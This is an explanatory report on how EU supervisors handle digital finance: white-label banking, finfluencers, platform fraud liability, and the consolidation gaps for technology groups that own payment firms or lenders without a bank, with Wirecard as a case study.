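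In a spring 2025 survey by the EBA (2025), 35% of the banks that replied used white labelling. Their partners used to be mainly other financial firms but are increasingly unregulated companies, such as online marketplaces. Banks use white labelling in their own countries and across borders. The survey figure shows that the practice is common among banks, but it does not measure how much business it brings in, and a bank with one small partner counts as much as a bank built around the model.

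The EBA's concerns about white labelling closely match those the ESAs had about platforms in 2022. Customers may not know who is responsible for the product or whom to contact, which also makes it easier for fraudsters to pose as the provider. Supervisors have less direct oversight of some partners. The EBA included white labelling in its supervisory priorities for 2026 and planned work on clearer disclosures, so that customers would know which firm they were dealing with and how to complain. These steps act on part of Recommendation 2 without new legislation.

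### Investment tips on social media

In Recommendation 10, the ESAs committed to monitoring the use of social media in finance. They were thinking mainly of "finfluencers", people with large online followings who discuss money and sometimes recommend investments. Trading apps had made it easy to act on a tip. One app reported 20 million users and was open to investors in all 27 member states. Some apps let customers share their trades on social media, and some had celebrated investment milestones with digital confetti.

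The evidence that social media leads people into bad investments was suggestive at best. The ESAs relied partly on a British survey of 517 people, which found that many investors with emotional or social motives did not see losing money as a real risk. French retail investors bought four times as many French shares in March 2020 as usual, but prices also crashed and the country went into lockdown that month. More concretely, EIOPA found that some insurance advertisements looked like posts by ordinary users and led to another company's website.

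The law already covered part of this. Anyone who publishes an investment recommendation in the EU must present it objectively and disclose their interests, and personal advice can require a licence. In October 2021, ESMA reminded influencers of the rules on recommendations. It had warned "zero-commission" brokers that July that their services were not really free, since some were paid by the trading firms to which they sent customers' orders. The EU has since banned those payments, and the last national exemption expired at the end of June 2026.

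The Commission's 2023 retail investment package would make investment firms responsible for marketing that they pay influencers to publish. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the package in December 2025, but firms do not yet have to comply with it. Holding the firm responsible is sensible because supervisors already know the firm and can fine it. This approach does not cover influencers who promote shares they own without any firm paying them. Supervisors still have to identify these influencers and then rely on the rules about recommendations and market manipulation.

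### What platforms themselves must do

The ESAs suggested that non-financial platforms should have to handle complaints and take part in out-of-court dispute resolution when they help to distribute financial services. Neither the 2023 directive nor the Digital Services Act contains this requirement. The Digital Services Act requires larger platforms to have a complaints system, but only for their decisions about content and accounts, so a customer could use it to challenge the removal of a post but not to complain about an insurance policy.

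Lawmakers have concentrated on fraud instead. Under the new Payment Services Regulation, banks would have to refund customers who were tricked by someone posing as their bank, in most cases within 15 business days. The version Parliament and the Council agreed on in November 2025 would let banks recover refunds from an online platform that knew about fraudulent content and did not remove it. Companies that advertise financial services on the largest platforms and search engines would also have to show that they are authorised to offer them.

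The check on advertisers may prove more useful than platform liability because it can keep a fraudulent advertisement from appearing. A platform becomes liable only after someone has told it about the fraud, and by then the first victims have lost their money.

The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted it on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A Parliament committee backed it on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reported that the final vote was due on 14 December. On 3 December, while the regulation was still pending, the Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

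## Technology groups that also provide financial services

Meta carries other companies' financial advertisements and has also provided financial services. Its subsidiary Facebook Payments International had a licence to issue electronic money until January 2025. The European Supervisory Authorities call a parent company and its subsidiaries a mixed-activity group if together they provide both financial and non-financial services.

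A car maker that owns a bank to finance its customers' cars also fits this definition, although the ESAs looked only at groups that rely on technology and data. The term "BigTech" covers only large technology companies with extensive customer networks, but includes those that provide no financial services. A BigTech company becomes a mixed-activity group when one of its subsidiaries starts to provide financial services, but not by renting cloud computing to banks.

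A technology group can own large financial companies without being a banking group or a financial conglomerate. A banking group contains at least one bank. Supervisors apply capital and risk rules to the bank and its related financial companies as if they were one firm. This is called prudential consolidation, and among other things it stops a group from counting the same capital twice, once in the parent and again in a subsidiary. A financial conglomerate, such as France's Crédit Agricole, does substantial business in insurance and also in banking or investment services. The Financial Conglomerates Directive of 2002 subjects the whole financial group to supplementary supervision.

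### BigTech's licences in the EU

In the data the EBA gathered for its 2021 study of platforms, eight BigTech groups had subsidiaries that provided regulated financial services in the EU. In their first joint stocktake, in 2023, the ESAs found licences mainly for payments, electronic money and insurance, a few for banking, and none for securities services.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Joint ESA stocktaking of BigTechs’ direct financial services activities* covered 13 groups, including Alphabet, Tencent, Uber and Vodafone. Eleven had subsidiaries providing financial services in the EU. Eight groups had a total of ten licensed subsidiaries: four electronic money firms, three insurers or insurance intermediaries, two payment firms and one bank.

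Eleven subsidiaries, from five groups, relied on exclusions in payments law that let them provide certain services without a licence. One exclusion covers payment instruments of limited use, such as store cards and vouchers. The other lets phone companies add small purchases, such as digital content or tickets, to a customer's bill. One of the 11, an Apple subsidiary, is also counted among the licensed companies because it has an insurance licence, so the combined total is 20 companies. Seven of the 11 belonged to Vodafone, so the total is a poor measure of how far technology companies have moved into banking.

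The ESAs found in their stocktake that BigTech subsidiaries had obtained no new licences since 2023 and had started no new types of financial service. However, they did not compare the volume or value of the subsidiaries' business. A payment firm can grow tenfold under the same licence, so these subsidiaries may still have grown rapidly.

BigTech companies have a much larger role in finance in some other countries. By early 2021, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe together handled more than 79% of transactions on India's instant payment network, and the network's operator had introduced a 30% cap on any one app's share. The ESAs gave several reasons why this had not happened in the EU. Complying with financial regulation is expensive, retail banking is competitive and has low profit margins, and many Europeans trust their existing banks. In insurance, technology companies lacked the historical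 data they needed to price policies. But they could buy that data, and younger customers might be more willing to use a technology company for financial services.

The main concern was that these groups could grow quickly, because they already had the customers, data and software. Problems could also spread within a group, for example if a fault in the technology business stopped payments. Respondents to ESMA added that finance is a sideline for these groups, which might affect their commitment to keeping a service going. One respondent, the financial subsidiary of a telecoms company, said its services depended on funding from its parent. The groups also have benefits. For example, a marketplace that sees a small shop's sales may be able to judge from them whether the shop can repay a loan, and so lend without collateral.

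### A large lender with no bank in the group

Suppose a technology group has assets of EUR 1,000 billion. Its payment firm and lending company hold EUR 60 billion of this, and its marketplace, advertising and cloud businesses hold the rest. The group has no bank, investment firm or insurer. For comparison, the European Central Bank (ECB) normally supervises a euro-area bank directly if it has more than EUR 30 billion in assets.

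Consolidated supervision under banking rules does not apply, because the group includes neither a bank nor one of the larger investment firms. The payment firm has to meet the capital rules in payments law, but only for its own business. The lender may need a national licence, depending on the country and the type of loan. No supervisor has to assess whether the two companies together have enough capital, or what would happen to them if the parent got into trouble.

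The parent is not a financial holding company either. It would need to have a bank or investment firm among its subsidiaries, and more than 50% of the group's equity, assets, revenue, staff or another relevant measure would have to come from financial business. Financial companies hold 6% of this group's assets, and the example assumes their share is similarly low on the other measures. The test is based on proportions, not absolute size, so the same EUR 60 billion of financial assets would exceed the 50% threshold if the group's non-financial assets shrank to EUR 50 billion.

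The Financial Conglomerates Directive does not apply to the group because it has no insurer and no bank or investment firm. The group would also fail the directive's size test, which requires financial companies to hold more than 40% of a group's total assets when an unregulated company heads it. Insurance and banking or investment must also each make up a significant part of the group's financial business, with the threshold normally set at 10%.

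Now suppose the group buys a bank with EUR 2 billion in assets. What happens next depends on where it puts the bank:

- If it places the bank, the payment firm and the lender under a new company that does nothing else, the new company passes the 50% test. Supervisors then consolidate all EUR 62 billion of financial business.
- If the technology parent owns the bank directly, the parent still fails the test. The bank's supervisor can ask the parent for information and monitor its dealings with the bank, but bank capital rules do not apply to the whole group. In some cases the supervisor can consolidate the bank with financial companies under the same management.

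The marketplace and advertising businesses stay outside consolidation in both cases. The European Supervisory Authorities worried that groups would choose their structure with these rules in mind. A group could also move so much data or technology business into its lending company that lending was no longer the company's "principal activity". Regardless of how many loans it made, the company might then no longer count as a financial institution.

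### Wirecard

The German company Wirecard processed payments for 250,000 merchants, including Aldi and Lidl, and owned a licensed bank. It joined the DAX 30, Germany's main share index, in September 2018. In June 2020 it announced that EUR 1.9 billion was missing from its escrow accounts, and it filed for insolvency days later. Outside the EU, Wirecard had relied on partner companies to process payments, saying that its own companies lacked the necessary licences. The three largest partners were in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines.

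Germany's financial supervisor had classified Wirecard, the parent company, as a technology company, so it supervised Wirecard's bank but not the group as a whole. The ESAs took the case as evidence that mixing financial and technology business can make a group hard to supervise, especially when much of the group is outside the EU. They also called for better cooperation with foreign authorities, some of which had been looking into Wirecard.

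Wirecard is weaker evidence for new rules on BigTech. Its main business was payments, so a better definition of a financial holding company could have brought it under group supervision without a new regime. Group supervision might not have helped, however, because the central problem was Wirecard's accounts. ESMA's November 2020 review examined how the German authorities had enforced financial reporting rules and did not deal with consolidation. Group capital rules would have relied on the same accounts, which could have led supervisors to conclude that Wirecard had plenty of capital.

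### New rules for groups

Recommendation 7a concerned the definitions of an ancillary services undertaking, a company whose main business supports a bank or insurer. Group supervision can include such a company even if it is unlicensed. The definition in insurance law covered property management, data processing, and health and care services. EIOPA wanted to add "any other digital services" and to include support provided through insurance intermediaries. Group supervision could then more easily include a technology subsidiary that helped an insurer price or sell policies. For banking, the ESAs welcomed the revised definitions the Commission proposed in 2021, but said these would not fully solve the problem with the 50% test.

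In Recommendation 7b, the ESAs asked the Commission to coordinate their work on whether groups like the one in the example needed their own consolidation rules. One option was to require a group to put its financial companies under an intermediate parent once they passed a certain size. In the example, supervisors would consolidate the EUR 60 billion of financial business, but not the marketplace, even if the group had no bank. Another option was to add consolidation rules to payments law for groups whose main financial business was payments. If such a group bought a very small bank, it could stay under those rules instead of moving to the ones for banks.

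Under Recommendation 7c, the ESAs would study supplementary supervision for groups whose financial business had reached a "critical level", which they did not specify. This supervision could cover governance, large transactions within the group, concentrations of risk and the capital set aside for financial business. For the largest groups, it could include non-financial companies, such as a data business that the group's payment firm relied on. The ESAs advised against extending the Financial Conglomerates Directive to technology groups, because it worked well for the stable bank-insurance groups it was designed for.

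In the example, better definitions alone would change little, because the group has no bank or insurer from which consolidation could start. An intermediate parent would let supervisors see the two financial companies together, but not how much they depended on the group's cloud business. Supplementary supervision could cover that dependence, though financial supervisors would have to examine businesses they know much less about.

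The ESAs cautioned that a thorough risk analysis still had to confirm how much the gap mattered, and that bank rules might not suit these groups. If a technology company and an insurer belong to the same group, and the parent has mixed business, supervisors mainly monitor transactions between the insurer and the rest of the group. EIOPA thought this was insufficient when the insurer depended heavily on the technology. But it considered full group supervision of technology companies disproportionate, partly because one company might have close links with several insurers. It preferred that each insurer cover these risks in its own risk and solvency assessment, which insurers already have to prepare.

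### Three ways for authorities to cooperate

A financial supervisor cannot settle a dispute about personal data, and a competition authority does not check whether a payment firm has enough capital. Recommendation 8 therefore proposed three forms of cooperation, which the Commission could combine:

- A voluntary committee of EU authorities for finance, data protection, competition, consumer protection and cybersecurity. Members would share information and assess markets together, but the committee would have no power to make policy.
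- Staff dedicated to digital financial markets within each authority, with formal powers to exchange data on shared concerns.
- Colleges of supervisors, which already bring together the authorities that oversee an international financial group. Supervisors could invite data protection or competition authorities to existing colleges, or set up voluntary ones for groups or platforms that had none.

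A college is the most useful model for a specific group because its members can compare what they know about the same companies. A general committee could spot trends but would be of little help if a particular payment firm was in trouble. Differences in authorities' secrecy rules are a legal obstacle for all three models, and the ESAs warned that existing arrangements might not allow authorities to exchange confidential information.

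### Activity rules or entity rules

Most respondents to ESMA preferred activity-based supervision, which they considered technology-neutral and fair to new and established firms. Some asked for a clearer definition of a mixed-activity group. They opposed classing individual financial firms as such groups on the basis of predefined activities, because they thought this would undermine the principle of "same business, same risks, same rules".

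*Regulating big techs in finance* (Carstens and colleagues, 2021), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper that the ESAs cited, supports entity-based rules, which would apply to a technology group as a whole and complement the licences it needs for each activity. The paper bases its case on the way a group's activities reinforce one another. The group collects data from its users and uses it to improve and add services, which attracts more users who provide more data.

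A respondent who agreed with this approach told ESMA that supervisors could map how a group's financial companies depended on its other businesses, require plans for winding them down, and coordinate inspections through an EU college. Another wanted strict internal barriers between a group's functions, each with its own controls.

A later BIS paper, *Big tech regulation: in search of a new framework* (2022) by Ehrentraud and colleagues, sets out three options. Governments could keep BigTech out of regulated finance, make it separate its financial business from the rest, or supervise the whole group under new rules. Separation is close to the intermediate parent in Recommendation 7b, and supervision of the whole group to Recommendation 7c.

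The case for entity rules is strongest for risks that a licence for one service cannot cover, such as dependence on a shared data centre or on the parent's funding. It is weaker for a group that only handles payments. EU law already makes payment firms protect customers' money from their other creditors, so the collapse of the parent would threaten the service more than the money. Other EU laws cover part of the wider risk. DORA deals with critical ICT providers, and the Digital Markets Act regulates the market power of "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. Group-wide capital rules are easier to justify for a large lender, because its losses could spread to the banks and investors that finance it.

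### What has changed since 2022

The 2024 bank capital regulation revised most of the definitions mentioned in Recommendation 7a. An ancillary services undertaking is now a company whose main activity is a direct extension of banking, is ancillary to banking or is similar to either. The test for a financial holding company now also counts financial business that the parent does itself. These changes make it harder for a group like Wirecard to avoid consolidation, but they do not affect a group without a bank or investment firm.

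The regulation also required the EBA to review the consolidation rules every two years. In 2022 the ESAs had expected the EBA to use this work to examine mixed-activity groups and intermediate parents. The first review, the EBA's *Report on consolidation* (2026), found the framework "overall robust and fit for purpose". The EBA asked the Commission to clarify how to determine a company's principal activity, which would address one of the loopholes the ESAs had identified. It also wanted supervisors to be able to consolidate more of the unregulated companies that a bank might feel obliged to rescue.

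None of the review's 12 recommendations would create rules for groups without a bank. Such a recommendation was unlikely because the EBA collected its data from 70 banks. Six of them belonged to fintech or digital groups and three to car makers, but a technology group that owned only a payment firm and a non-bank lender could not have been in the sample. The EBA's guidelines on ancillary services undertakings, published at the same time, cover technology-driven services within banking groups.

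In insurance, the revised Solvency II directive will apply from 30 January 2027. It will make it easier for supervisors to treat companies as a group when they are managed together but do not own one another. This should help with technology companies closely tied to an insurer, but the group must still include an insurer.

The ESAs had expected the review of payments law to consider consolidated supervision, but the pending payments reform does not appear to introduce it. By December 2026, the Commission also does not appear to have proposed revising the Financial Conglomerates Directive for technology groups or creating any other EU regime for mixed-activity groups.

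The idea still has supporters. *Neo-conglomerates and EU regulatory perimeter challenges*, by Athanassiou, Czák-Ludwig and Di Gabriele, proposes an EU financial holding structure for large and complex groups that have no bank. The ECB published the paper, but it expresses only the authors' own views. The groups would face group-wide capital and reporting requirements, need plans for handling a failure, and be overseen by a college of supervisors. The ESAs would lead the supervision of the most significant groups. The paper's five case studies can show how risks might go unnoticed, but not how common or costly the problem is. The paper does confirm that capital rules for payments, crypto-asset services and non-bank lending generally still apply to each company separately.

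The high-level group that the Commission set up in 2023 under the Digital Markets Act is the closest match to the cooperation committee in Recommendation 8. It brings together European bodies and networks for telecoms, data protection, competition, consumer protection and audiovisual media, and advises the Commission on how the act fits with other laws. The ESAs are not members. They have continued to monitor BigTech through the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators, a network of financial supervisors that existed before the advice and carried out the 2025 stocktake. They now plan to share more data on the financial services that BigTechs offer, including indirectly through white labelling.
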